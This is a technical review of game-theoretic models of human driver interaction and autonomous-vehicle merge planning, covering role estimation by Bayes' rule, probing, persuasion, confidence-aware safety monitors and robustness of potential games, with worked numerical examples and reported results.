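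In the model from the 2023 preprint *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, an erratic driver seems riskier to the others. Each driver holds a belief about where the other car will be t seconds ahead. The variance of that belief is ½t²σ², where σ² is (1/3)² plus the variance of the other car's accelerations that the driver remembers. If the other car has held a steady speed, the standard deviation 3 seconds ahead is 0.7 metres. It rises to 2.2 metres if the car's acceleration has varied with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared. The model adds a second, wider distribution to allow for surprises such as emergency braking.

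Drivers' risk thresholds determine who adjusts, as roles do in a game. In pair 3, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63. The left driver therefore became uneasy first and did nearly all the adjusting, both in the simulator and in the model. A driver who is ahead also tolerates slightly more risk, but at equal speeds a 4-metre lead raises the upper threshold by only 0.012.

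Siebinga and colleagues simulated the same 990 runs:

| | Human drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| **Collisions** | 28 | 29 |
| **Average gap at the merge point** | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |

The model also reproduced the triangular speed patterns and the effect of position on who goes first, but the effect of speed was weaker than in the human data. It predicted the gaps in individual conditions poorly, and some simulated drivers stopped completely, which no human driver did. This happened when one simulated driver accelerated and then changed its plan just as the other was braking in response.

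This is a partial test of the model. The thresholds came from each driver's speed change in the first second after taking control, so the later part of each run was a prediction. But the researchers tuned the noise and timing by hand to match the same data, and they didn't fit a game-theoretic model to the runs for comparison. The model still optimises whenever a driver replans, but it treats safety as a limit rather than as part of the payoff.

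Matching several aspects of human behavior at once is harder than matching one average. Mohammad and colleagues had two general-purpose language models from 2025 drive both cars in the same task, without fitting them to the data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept almost exactly the same average gap as the human drivers but collided in 25% of runs, versus 2.8% for people. OpenAI's o3 had no collisions but kept gaps more than twice as large, and both of its cars adjusted their speed in about 95% of runs.

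*Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) extends the model to a motorway with steering and right of way. The merging driver has a slightly lower risk threshold than the mainline driver (0.625 on average, compared with 0.65), and so usually acts first to avoid a conflict. The mainline driver's belief that the merging car will move over rises from 0 at the start of the merge lane to 63% halfway along and 98% at the end. The merging car changed lanes toward the end of the merge lane in 898 of 900 simulations. The researchers took the parameters from earlier studies or tuned them by hand, so the simulations show that the model can produce plausible merges but don't show that it predicts how particular drivers behave.

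### Games fitted to real drivers

Game models may predict where cars go even if drivers don't solve games. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, tested this on traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C. In a differential game, each player controls its motion continuously, here through steering and acceleration, instead of choosing one of a few actions. Khakpour and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves and don't claim that drivers solve for it.

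Each driver's cost function combines speed, lane position, comfort, the gap to the car ahead and the risk of a collision. Ten parameters vary from driver to driver, including a delay in perceiving other cars. The program starts with every car driving to its destination as if alone, then adjusts all the plans together until they are close to an equilibrium. A search procedure picks the parameters whose equilibrium comes closest to the recorded trajectories.

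The fitted game reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles with an average error of 1.00 metre, but each car had its own parameters, and the program was given the place and time at which it would finish. For 96 vehicles outside the fitting data, when the program used average parameters and was given only the route, the error was 7.42 metres. About 90% of the squared error was along the path, meaning that the simulated cars mostly followed the right path but were ahead of or behind the real ones. Missing data on traffic-light phases caused some of this timing error.

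The most informative comparison is with two versions of the same model without the game. In the independent version, each driver reacts to a fixed forecast of the others. In the cooperative version, the drivers minimise their total cost. All three models fitted the original trajectories about equally well, with errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that drivers play a game. Differences appeared when Khakpour and colleagues split the 819 vehicles into ten groups and predicted each group with parameters from the other nine. The test also included a model that learns one payoff formula from all the drivers, and SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with rule-based drivers.

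| Model | Error with another car nearby | Error with no car nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash game** | 7.62 m | 7.16 m |
| **Independent drivers** | 8.09 m | 7.23 m |
| **Cooperative drivers** | 8.04 m | 7.31 m |
| **One learned payoff formula** | 8.55 m | 8.10 m |
| **SUMO** | 10.68 m | 11.72 m |

The game's error is 0.47 metres lower than the independent version's when another car is nearby, but only 0.07 metres lower otherwise. The improvement therefore appears where mutual anticipation should matter, though it reduces the error by only about 6%. The cooperative version amounts to giving every driver an altruism coefficient of 1/2 in Geary and colleagues' simpler formula. Its larger error is evidence against the idea that drivers weigh everyone's interests equally, but not against a smaller degree of altruism.

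The median fitted delay was 1.3 seconds, while Li and colleagues found that about 64% of detected responses came within 0.4 seconds. Many of those quick responses may be anticipation, or reactions to something both drivers could see.

The game failed mainly in tight conflicts. Khakpour and colleagues built 93 scenarios from recorded pairs of cars on crossing or merging routes, shifting one car so that the two would arrive within 2 seconds of each other. With a weight of 100 on avoiding conflicts, the simulated cars collided in 43% of scenarios. Raising the weight to 1,000 cut this to 12%, and also making the penalty for contact much stiffer cut it to zero.

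Khakpour and colleagues could not estimate the right weight from the recordings, because the cars rarely came close enough for it to matter. For 71% of the drivers with a conflict partner, changing the weight made almost no difference to the fit, so the researchers set it from safety targets. This made the simulator safer, but its behavior in a close contest comes from the designers' choices, not from observed drivers.

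### Which assumptions hold up

The evidence supports treating the two drivers' choices as interdependent and assigning roles based on the situation. When one car was clearly ahead, pairs of drivers nearly always agreed on the order without exchanging signals. A rule based on distance, like the one in Li, Yao and colleagues' right-of-way list, is therefore closer to human behavior than a rule that always makes the lane-changer the leader. A motorway rule would also have to favor the mainline car. With replanning, the same rule can be used for every merge.

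Continuous optimisation does not accurately describe how people use the pedals, though this may do little harm in a planner that replans several times a second. If drivers hold one acceleration until they change their minds, an abrupt change is better evidence of their intentions than the steady stretch before it.

The least supported assumption is that the payoffs are known. In a closely contested merge, the order depends on how much risk each driver will accept, and ordinary traffic recordings contain few such merges. In the simulator's evenly matched condition, drivers split almost evenly on the order, and a planner's fixed rule would have no basis for choosing one. The automated car would therefore have to infer the order from the other driver's first move.

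## Estimating the other driver's role while driving

When two cars are evenly matched and can't exchange messages, the automated car has no rule for which goes first. It can start undecided and keep updating its estimate of the other driver's role as it watches the other car move. Only this estimate changes, while the payoffs and structure of the game stay fixed.

In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) present a Leader-Follower Game Controller for merging from an on-ramp. It takes its two driver models from Li, Yao and colleagues' intersection game, in which the follower prepares for the leader's worst action and the leader expects the follower to do so. Right-of-way rules assigned the roles at the intersection, but on the ramp the automated car has to infer which role each mainline driver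 has taken.

### One belief for each mainline car

At every planning step, the merging car chooses among 162 candidate trajectories. Each one specifies whether and when to start the lane change, which takes 3 seconds, and whether and when to abandon it and return. Each mainline car has 81 candidates, which differ only in acceleration over time because the model assumes that these cars stay in their lane. The payoff rewards avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and keeping a comfortable distance.

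The game predicts what each mainline car would do next as a leader and as a follower. Solving it for every position the cars might reach takes too long, so Liu and colleagues trained a neural network beforehand to reproduce its solutions. The network makes the model faster, but it adds no knowledge of how people drive because it was trained on solved games rather than recorded driving.

A leader in this model intends to go first but doesn't always do so. The merging car's penalty for running off the end of the lane is larger than for squeezing into a tight gap, but smaller than for a collision. As the lane runs out, moving over increasingly becomes its best trajectory, even in front of a leader, provided the cars won't collide. A leader anticipates this and slows down to keep a comfortable distance. Fixed payoffs and replanning are enough to produce this kind of forced merge.

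The controller keeps a separate belief for each mainline car. Let b be the probability that the driver is a follower. After each step, the controller compares the car's actual state with the state each role predicted, which gives two prediction errors, r_F for the follower model and r_L for the leader model. Liu and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution N, so a role with a smaller error becomes more likely:

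b_new = b·N(r_F) / [b·N(r_F) + (1 − b)·N(r_L)].

Bouton and colleagues' running estimate of cooperativeness uses the same rule, but here a game supplies the predictions.

Suppose that only acceleration counts, that a leader would accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, that a follower would brake at the same rate, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The car then eases off a little more at each step:

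| Observed acceleration (m/s²) | How much likelier from a follower | Belief in "follower" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 times | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 2.7 times | 0.80 |
| −0.8 | 5.0 times | 0.95 |

The driver never brakes as hard as the follower model predicts, but three weak pieces of evidence for the same role together produce a strong belief.

In this example, an acceleration a multiplies the odds of "follower" by exp(−2a/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The result depends heavily on σ, which the designer chooses. With σ = 2, the same three observations raise the belief only to 0.68. With σ = 0.5, the first observation alone raises it to 0.83.

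The belief also depends on how much the two predictions differ. If a leader and a follower would both hold their speed, as they might while the cars are far apart, no observation can distinguish them.

Another weakness is that the controller models each mainline car only in relation to the merging car. A driver who brakes for slow traffic ahead looks the same as one who brakes to make room, so the controller's belief that the driver is a follower rises in both cases.

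### A limit on the risk of being wrong

The controller computes an expected payoff for each of the 162 trajectories, weighting the leader and follower predictions by their probabilities. It rejects any trajectory whose estimated probability of becoming unsafe exceeds 10%, carries out the first step of the best remaining one, and plans again.

Each role leads to one prediction, so the 10% limit covers only uncertainty about roles. If merging would cause a collision with a leader but not with a follower, the car may merge only when its belief that the other driver is a follower is at least 0.9. In the example above, that happens after the third observation. The 10% is not the expected crash rate, because the car can still abandon a lane change when its belief shifts.

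With several mainline cars, the controller adds up the risk from each one, so two cars with a 6% risk each would rule out a trajectory that either car alone would allow. The sum is never less than the true probability that at least one pair becomes unsafe, so the limit holds even if the drivers' roles are related.

Payoffs alone would give a different threshold. In the 2×2 example, the merging car should go when the chance that the other driver yields is above 5/6 (0.83). If the crash penalty were −100 instead of −10, the threshold would be 0.98. With a separate limit on risk, the designer doesn't have to express the whole safety requirement as a crash penalty.

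### Tests from matched models to recorded traffic

Liu and colleagues tested the controller in three sets of simulations. In the first, the three mainline cars followed the leader and follower models exactly. The controller started with a belief of 0.5 that each car was a leader. It identified the roles in all four combinations shown, then merged in front of the first follower or, when all three cars were leaders, behind them all.

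The mainline cars in the second set used the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula that has no leader or follower roles. A yielding driver followed the merging car as if it were already in the lane, and the others followed the car ahead. The controller again merged without a collision in all four cases shown. In one of them, no driver was yielding, but all of them kept a headway of 1.5 seconds. The controller wrongly classified the second car as a probable follower, but the gap in front of that car was large enough for the merge.

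The third set used recordings of about 6,000 vehicles on US Highway 101, made as congestion built up between 7:50 and 8:20 a.m. Liu and colleagues found 198 merges, put their controller in charge of each merging car and replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements. The controller completed 193 merges, failed to merge in 4 cases and collided in 1. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to beliefs that never became firm enough and to traffic too dense to leave a safe gap.

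The recorded cars couldn't react to the controller, which makes the 97.5% success rate hard to interpret. A real driver might have braked and prevented a collision. But a human driver had completed all of these merges, so the recording often contains a gap that other drivers had made for that person. The controller's beliefs were also based on how drivers responded to the human, who may have been in a different position from the simulated car.

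One collision in 198 merges is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 8,000 and 3 in 100. Liu and colleagues didn't run another planner on the same merges, so we can't tell from this result how much the belief about the other driver's role contributed.

The controller assumes that a driver keeps the same role throughout the merge. It also has to choose a single trajectory that is acceptable under its current belief, even though it will have more information a second later. Later planners have addressed both limitations and estimated things other than roles.

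### Aggressiveness, driving style and equilibrium

According to *Game Theoretic Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2019), aggressiveness is harder to estimate than a role because it has no widely accepted definition. Qingyu Zhang of Texas A&M (not the lead author of the TU Delft planner) argues that because drivers differ, "a fixed model is groundless", whether a designer chose its parameters by hand or fitted them to data. A fitted model may describe traffic as a whole, but it still treats every driver alike.

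Zhang's alternative is to estimate the weights in the other driver's cost function during the encounter. The method assumes that the driver also plans by model predictive control (MPC) and cares about speed, gentle acceleration and distance from other cars. It works as follows:

1. Watch the driver for a full planning horizon, and treat the observed accelerations as if they were a single plan.
2. Compute what a driver with the currently estimated weights would have done from the same starting point.
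3. Look for weights that make the observed driving cheaper than the computed driving by as large a margin as possible, over all the observations so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is close to zero.

Some behavior reveals nothing about the weights. A driver who is already braking as hard as the car allows could have many different sets of weights, just as minimising (x + 1)² and minimising (x + 2)² both give x = 1 if x has to be at least 1. Zhang's program therefore waits for observations that include a point where no such limit applies. Zhang reports that the method identified the weights of simulated drivers well, but those drivers used the same kind of MPC that the method assumes. According to He and colleagues, a 2019 journal paper by Zhang and others instead uses a single aggressiveness parameter, which the car also estimates from observed behavior.

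The planner in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* describes a driver by one number between 0 and 1, the weight the driver puts on travel time, with the remainder on comfort. It starts with the whole interval and uses the midpoint, 0.5, as its estimate. It narrows the interval only when the mainline car does not behave as predicted.

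Suppose the game predicts that drivers above 0.4 will accelerate and those below it will yield. With an estimate of 0.5, the planner expects the car to accelerate. If the car slows down instead, the upper end of the interval drops to 0.4 and the estimate becomes 0.2. If the planner had expected the car to yield and it sped up, the lower end would have risen.

This approach needs no assumption about noise, but it ignores how hard the driver brakes. The interval can also only shrink, so if a driver slows down once for an unrelated reason, the planner may rule out the true value for the rest of the merge. Bayes' rule would only make that value less likely, and later observations could raise its probability again.

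In one simulated merge, the automated car sped up after about 2 seconds, and half a second later the mainline car beside it accelerated to keep it from merging. The automated car revised its estimate of that driver's role and merged in front of a more cautious driver further back. When the driver beside it was cautious, the automated car merged ahead of that driver instead.

Over 100 runs, the planner that estimates the other driver's style had no collisions, and neither did a Nash planner. A Stackelberg planner collided in 1% of runs, and a planner that samples trajectories collided in 6%. The planners also differed in their payoffs and the games they solved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating style.

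The TU Delft planner estimates which equilibrium the mainline driver is playing. It updates its belief about "assert" and "yield" by the same rule as Liu and colleagues and also assumes that the driver doesn't switch between them. The main difference is that its planned trajectory branches, so only the first part has to suit both possibilities.

In a simplified example with two branches, the merging car should accelerate at 1 metre per second squared if the other driver yields and brake at 2 if the driver asserts. With a quadratic penalty for departing from each plan and a 70% belief in "yield", the best first acceleration shared by both branches is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, or nearly constant speed. If the belief rises to 95%, it becomes 0.85, so the car commits gradually as it becomes more certain of the other driver's role.

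Zhang and colleagues tested their branching planner on 100 on-ramp situations from the INTERACTION recordings, each 4 seconds long. They ran each situation once with the other cars replaying their recorded movements and once with simulated drivers that could react. In the replays, only this planner and their earlier Nash planner avoided every collision. The other planners tended to crash when they assumed another car would cooperate and it didn't. When the other cars could react, collisions were far less common, and even a planner that assumed everyone would yield did well.

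Results from replays and reactive simulations are therefore not comparable. Replays understate the performance of a planner that relies on others to react, and reactive simulations can overstate it. Branching didn't reduce collisions, because the Nash planner had none even without it. It increased the safety margin in most situations and made steering smoother, but slightly slowed progress into the lane.

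### Drivers who change their minds

In one of the recorded situations, the mainline car slowed down for 1 second and then accelerated. Every planner shown began the lane change and then tried to cancel it. One collided, the Nash planner returned to its lane safely, and the branching planner did so with more room.

A belief that assumes fixed roles responds slowly to such a change. In the earlier example, suppose the driver brakes at 0.5 for ten steps, then accelerates at 0.5. After the ten steps of braking, the belief in "follower" is 0.99995. Each step of acceleration cancels one step of braking, so the belief stays above the 0.9 needed to go ahead until the eighth step of acceleration.

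Liu and colleagues start from a general formula that allows for drivers who switch roles, but they set the switching probability to zero. If it were 5% per step, the first contrary observation in the example would lower the belief to 0.82, so the car would notice the change much sooner. However, the belief would never rise above 0.97, so a risk limit stricter than 3% would keep the car from ever going ahead.

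### Persuading a driver to yield

In the model by He and colleagues, the automated car can bring about a change of role. A simulated driver who believes that both cars have the same role may switch, and the driver's willingness is the probability of switching.

The automated car plans in two stages. In the first, it assumes that the other driver keeps their current role. It then predicts how its movements up to that point will have changed the driver's view and whether the driver will switch roles, and it uses this prediction to plan the second stage. Since the driver can have either of two roles in each stage, every plan has four possible futures. The car may carry out a plan only if the estimated risk of coming too close is at most 2%.

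In the simulation, two cars approach an intersection on crossing roads. The automated car starts 20 metres from the crossing point at 4 metres per second, and the human's car starts within 5 metres of that distance and within 1 metre per second of that speed. The car that reaches the entrance first has the right of way. When the automated car used the ordinary leader-follower model and the human started as leader, the human went first in all 1,000 runs. With the persuasive planner, the automated car went first in 87.8% of runs.

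He and colleagues then gave the automated car a wrong estimate of the driver's willingness. The table shows how often the automated car went first.

| True willingness | Assumed willingness | Human starts as leader | Human starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 96.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 38.9% |
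| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0% | 1.2% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness made little difference, but underestimating it by five points ended persuasion. He and colleagues link this sudden drop to the 2% limit, and the link follows from their switching rule. If L is the automated car's belief that the driver is currently a leader and p is the assumed willingness, the probability that the driver still insists on going first after seeing the automated car claim the lead is L(1 − p).

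At p = 0.98, this is at most 2% even if the driver is certainly a leader, so the car may always try. At p = 0.95, it stays within the 2% limit only if L, the estimated probability that the driver is a leader, is 0.4 or less. L starts at 0.5 and rises if the driver is a leader, so the car never tries. A driver who starts as a follower pushes L down, and the automated car still went first in 38.9% of runs. At p = 0.70, L would have to fall below 0.07 before the car could try.

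The opposite error does little harm because the simulated driver can reconsider at every step. A driver with a willingness of 0.3 has an 83% chance of switching within five steps. The planner, however, allows for only one role change per plan. If it allowed for two, the remaining risk at p = 0.95 would be at most 0.05², or 0.25%, provided the second change came early enough to avoid a collision. The sudden drop therefore comes from the planner's simplified forecast as well as the limit.

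A car couldn't tell a willingness of 0.95 from one of 0.98 during a single encounter. Even across many drivers, estimating a 2% refusal rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 200 encounters.

No run ended in a collision, but all the drivers were simulated and had a built-in tendency to give way to an apparent leader, which real drivers may not have. In Geary et al.'s keyboard experiment, participants in a rush crashed into an automated car that claimed the gap. A mainline driver on a motorway also usually has priority, and so has more reason not to give way. He et al. name tests with human drivers and comparisons with non-persuasive planners as future work.

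### Probing for an answer

A car can also act in order to find something out. Liu and colleagues already have the merging car move toward the lane marking and signal before the estimation begins, so that the mainline drivers know what it intends. In their 2021 work on active altruism learning, Geary and colleagues treat a small move of this kind as an action in the game, with its own payoffs. The merging car's payoff comes first:

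| | Mainline car yields | Mainline car continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | 3, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Go behind** | 0, −2 | 1, 3 |
| **Probe** | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |

The merging car has to estimate the mainline driver's altruism coefficient α, the weight the driver gives to the merging car's payoff. With these numbers, the driver yields to a car that goes ahead if α is above 5/18 (about 0.28), but yields to a probe only if α is above 0.5. If the merging car goes behind, the driver continues whatever α is, so going behind gives no information about α.

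If every α from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected payoff is −0.61 for going ahead, 0.5 for probing and 1 for going behind. A planner that always takes the highest expected payoff goes behind and learns nothing, so it makes the same choice at the next step. Geary and colleagues call this passive inference. It can fail even when the other driver was willing to make room.

Probing becomes the better choice when the merging car plans two steps ahead. Half of all drivers yield to the probe, and the car can then go ahead, which is worth 3. If the driver doesn't yield, the car goes behind, which is worth 1. The second step is therefore worth 2 on average, and the two steps together are worth 2.5, compared with 2 for going behind twice.

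Geary and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a bonus for learning to each action's payoff. One version, information gain, measures how much the action reduces uncertainty about α. Their own version, expected reward gain, measures how much the new knowledge would change the payoffs that the car expects. They simulated a lane change with a fairly selfish driver and a very altruistic one:

| Bonus | Driver with α = 0.2 | Driver with α = 0.9 |
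|---|---|---|
| **None** | Goes behind at once | Goes behind at once |
| **Information gain** | Probes, then goes behind | Probes, the driver gives way, but it still goes behind |
| **Expected reward gain** | Probes, tries to go ahead, gives up, goes behind | Probes for longer, then goes ahead |

Information gain can also reward a car for learning things it can't use. In another example from Geary and colleagues, the car already knows it can get its best outcome. The information bonus for a further test still rises from 0.45 to 0.6, while the expected-reward bonus falls from 1.25 to 0.41. The second property, which they call information sufficiency, is that the incentive to explore fades once a test's result would no longer improve the decision.

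The case of the selfish driver shows the danger of their method. After the driver refuses the probe, α must be below 0.5. If it is above 0.28, the driver will still yield to a car that actually moves ahead, so the merging car moves ahead to find out. The chance that the driver will yield is only 4 in 9, and moving ahead has an expected payoff of −4.2. The learning bonus therefore leads the car to cut in front of a driver who will probably not give way. The simulated car withdrew in time, but a hard limit on risk like Liu and colleagues' would have ruled out the attempt.

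Probing has had only limited testing with a human driving the other car. Zhang's dissertation also describes a simpler controller, which signals or moves slightly sideways and then solves a separate Stackelberg game for each nearby gap. It uses a fixed model of the other drivers and estimates nothing about them. In a driving simulator, a human driver blocked the car's attempt to change lanes, but the controller kept solving the games from the latest positions and completed the lane change later.

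## When a driver fits none of the model's types

An estimator whose only types are leader and follower classifies every driver as one or the other. Bayes' rule compares the types with each other and scales their probabilities to add up to 1, so a type that predicts a driver badly can still end up with nearly all the probability if the other type does even worse.

In the earlier example, a leader accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, a follower brakes at the same rate, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the mainline car suddenly brakes at 6 metres per second squared, perhaps because there is debris on the road. This is five standard deviations from the prediction for a follower, an error that a true follower would produce in fewer than one in a million observations. But it is seven standard deviations from the prediction for a leader, so it multiplies the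 odds that the car is a follower by exp(12), or about 160,000. If the model initially considered the two types equally likely, its probability that the car is a follower rises above 0.9999.

The planner would then count the hard braking as evidence that the driver is making room, and the merging car could pull into the stretch of road that the driver is braking for. A 10% risk limit like the one in the Leader-Follower Game Controller wouldn't prevent this, because the controller calculates risk from the same belief. The error would also last, because such a belief changes slowly when evidence contradicts it.

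### A third hypothesis

A designer can add a third type, "neither", that allows for a wide range of accelerations. In this example, it has a mean acceleration of 0, a standard deviation of 6 and a prior of 1%, while leader and follower each have a prior of 49.5%. The table shows the beliefs after a single observation.

| Observed acceleration (m/s²) | Follower | Leader | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
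| 0 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.3% |
| −0.8 | 83.0% | 16.8% | 0.3% |
| −4.5 | 46% | under 0.1% | 54% |
| −6 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.8% |

"Neither" spreads its probability thinly, so it fits ordinary driving worse than the model's types do. But an observation of −6 is about 27,000 times as likely under "neither" as under the follower model, which more than offsets its small prior.

The "neither" type forecasts only a wide range of accelerations. If the acceleration lasts for 2 seconds, an error of one standard deviation puts the mainline car 12 metres from its predicted position under "neither", compared with 2 metres under "follower". While "neither" has most of the probability, the merging car should reject plans that depend for safety on the driver being a leader or on the driver being a follower. It should keep those that are safe for anything the other car can physically do, which usually means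 staying in its lane with room to stop or to take a later gap. If it is already halfway across the line, going back may be more dangerous than finishing, so it has to check both.

The emergency braking still counts in the comparison between leader and follower, so it again becomes overwhelming evidence for "follower" once the probability of "neither" falls. The designer should therefore exclude the braking from that comparison.

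A broad third type, "neither", detects only extreme behavior. A distracted driver who holds a steady speed has an acceleration of 0, halfway between the accelerations predicted for the other two types, and the belief in "neither" stays below 1% however long the driver holds that speed.

### How well the game explains a driver

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, grade the fit on a scale instead of adding one catch-all type. The human driver can be the leader or the follower in a Stackelberg game, and chooses a trajectory u with a probability proportional to

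exp(β·R(u)),

where R(u) is the driver's payoff. For a follower, R(u) depends on the automated car's planned trajectory, and for a leader, on the automated car's best reply to u. Tian and colleagues call β the driver's rationality. If β is large, the driver nearly always takes the best trajectory. If it is close to 0, all trajectories are about equally likely.

The car can't observe the role or β, so it keeps a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). It updates this belief by Bayes' rule from the recent movements of both cars. If the driver's behavior fits one of the roles, the belief moves to that role with a high β. If it fits neither, the belief moves to β = 0.1. A low β means the game explains the driver's behavior poorly, although the driver may have good reasons for it.

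Suppose a driver has three options worth 0, −1 and −2, whichever role the driver has. The probability of taking the worst one is practically zero at β = 20, 9% at β = 1 and 30% at β = 0.1. If the three values of β start out equally likely and the driver takes the worst option, the belief in β = 0.1 rises to 77%, and then to 92% if the driver takes it again.

To decide which actions to guard against, the car then averages the predictions over all combinations of role and β and drops every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. It treats the most extreme acceleration, braking and turning in the remaining trajectories as the limits of what the driver might do. In the example, the driver has to take the best option 12 times in a row before the car drops the worst one, but taking the worst option once brings it back.

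### From feared actions to a safety check

The limits on the other driver's actions go into a safety monitor, a program that leaves the planner in control until a collision is about to become unavoidable and then takes over. The monitor finds that point with backward reachability analysis, which works back from collisions to the states that could lead to them. The analysis treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the automated car tries to keep the cars apart and the other driver tries to make them collide. A state is unsafe if the other driver could force a collision within 2 seconds despite the automated car's best efforts. Wider limits make the set of unsafe states larger.

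Suppose a car merges in front of a mainline car that is 3 m/s faster, and the merging car can accelerate at 2 m/s². If the mainline driver might accelerate at 3 m/s², the gap could shrink by 3·2 + ½·(3 − 2)·2² = 8 metres in 2 seconds, so any smaller gap is unsafe. If the mainline driver accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s², the same formula gives 3 metres.

The reachability game takes too long to solve while driving, so Tian and colleagues computed unsafe sets in advance for many different limits. The car looks up the one that applies.

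The simulations covered a roundabout merge and a highway lane change, with 20 interactions for each kind of driver. The planner always assumed the human was a follower, so there were some mistakes for the monitor to correct. The table compares the method with a monitor that guards against every physically possible action. The override rate is how often the monitor took control from the planner.

| Scenario and simulated driver | Override rate, worst-case monitor | Override rate, confidence-aware monitor | Gain in the automated car's payoff |
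|---|---|---|---|
| **Roundabout: plays the game well** | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| **Roundabout: plays it noisily** | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| **Roundabout: ignores the other car** | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| **Highway: plays the game well** | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| **Highway: plays it noisily** | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| **Highway: ignores the other car** | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

Neither monitor allowed a collision, but zero in 20 interactions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. When the driver ignored the other car, the confidence-aware monitor behaved almost exactly like the worst-case one, as intended.

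Tian and colleagues then removed each half of the method in turn. Without β, the monitor estimated only the role and treated the game's predictions as fully reliable. Its override rate fell to 11.3 against the driver who ignored the other car at the roundabout, but the cars collided in 25% of interactions. Without the game, the monitor kept β but modeled people as driving as if they were alone. A driver who slows down for the automated car looks irrational under that model, so confidence stayed low even with a cooperative driver. The override rate was 24.7, about the same as the worst-case monitor's.

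Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 pairs of cars from the INTERACTION recordings, treating one car in each pair as the automated one. The confidence-aware unsafe sets were considerably smaller than the worst-case ones, and real drivers entered them less often. Drivers still entered them sometimes, so the monitor would have interfered with some ordinary human driving. Even unsafe sets built from each driver's actual extremes of acceleration and steering were more cautious than real drivers. The replayed cars could not react to the monitor, and the payoffs in the driver model came from the same collection of recordings, which may make the model's fit look better than it is.

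### Planning for a belief that may change

Widening the model's limit on a driver's acceleration can come too late to guarantee safety. In the numerical example, a merging car can safely accept a 5-metre gap if the mainline driver's acceleration is limited to 0.5. If the driver then accelerates at 3, the required gap grows to 8 metres, which puts the merging car inside the larger unsafe set, where no action guarantees an escape.

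*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses a filter whose state includes the belief about the other driver's type as well as the cars' positions and speeds. Before allowing a move, the filter accounts for how that belief could change afterwards. It stops guarding against a type once that type's probability falls below a threshold, and it guards against every action open to the remaining types.

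In Hu's simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine points. This person, acting as the car's opponent, learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform, so the car could not quickly tell which limits applied to them.

A neural network approximates the filter, and its errors could make it unsafe. The standard way to certify such a filter is to simulate many runs from random starting points and count the failures. By the formula Hu uses, 299 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. If one run fails, 473 are needed. Hu certifies and uses the filter only where the inference is likely to be reliable, because otherwise failures in one region shrink the certified safe set everywhere. In the simulation, this certified a considerably larger set than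 the standard method did.

The guarantee still depends on the list of types, each with a known range of actions. If a driver does something outside all those ranges, the filter does not account for it. Hu's method therefore handles a driver who is hard to classify better than one who fits no type.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no types or payoffs. The car starts with a set of accelerations that another driver might use and enlarges it whenever it observes one outside the set. Along the direction of travel, for example, a range of −1 to 1 becomes −6 to 1 after the driver brakes at 6. The car then prepares for more hard braking but not for hard acceleration. The "neither" type allows for both equally, and one emergency stop isn't enough to show which assumption is right.

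The set can only grow during an encounter. If it covers the worst case from the start, no observation can enlarge it. To limit the loss of speed, the planner computes an efficient trajectory together with a backup that avoids every place the other car could reach. Yang and colleagues report better efficiency and comfort in simulations and physical experiments.

Caution can also depend on the automated car's own driving policy, as in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), where the safety filter becomes stricter when a trained policy is less confident. In preliminary tests on small cars, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter under the conditions the policy was designed for, and the safety of the most conservative one outside them. Because the cars were driving laps, the tests give little indication of how the filter would handle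 a contested merge.

### Robustness without estimation

*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) works out how wrong a fixed potential game can be before its solution changes. In a potential game, whenever one car alone changes its action, a single function F of all the cars' actions changes by exactly as much as that car's own cost. Minimising F once therefore gives a Nash equilibrium.

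Driving costs form a potential game if both cars in each pair have the same collision penalty. Right-of-way rules break this condition because they make one of the two cars responsible for avoiding a collision. Game projection replaces the original game with the closest potential game. This took 0.05 seconds on average on a laptop.

An equilibrium of the new game is also an equilibrium of the original if the costs have not changed too much. If each cost is off by at most d, the difference between two costs is off by at most 2d. The equilibrium therefore holds in the original game as long as d is no more than the robustness margin, which is half of the smallest amount any car would lose by switching.

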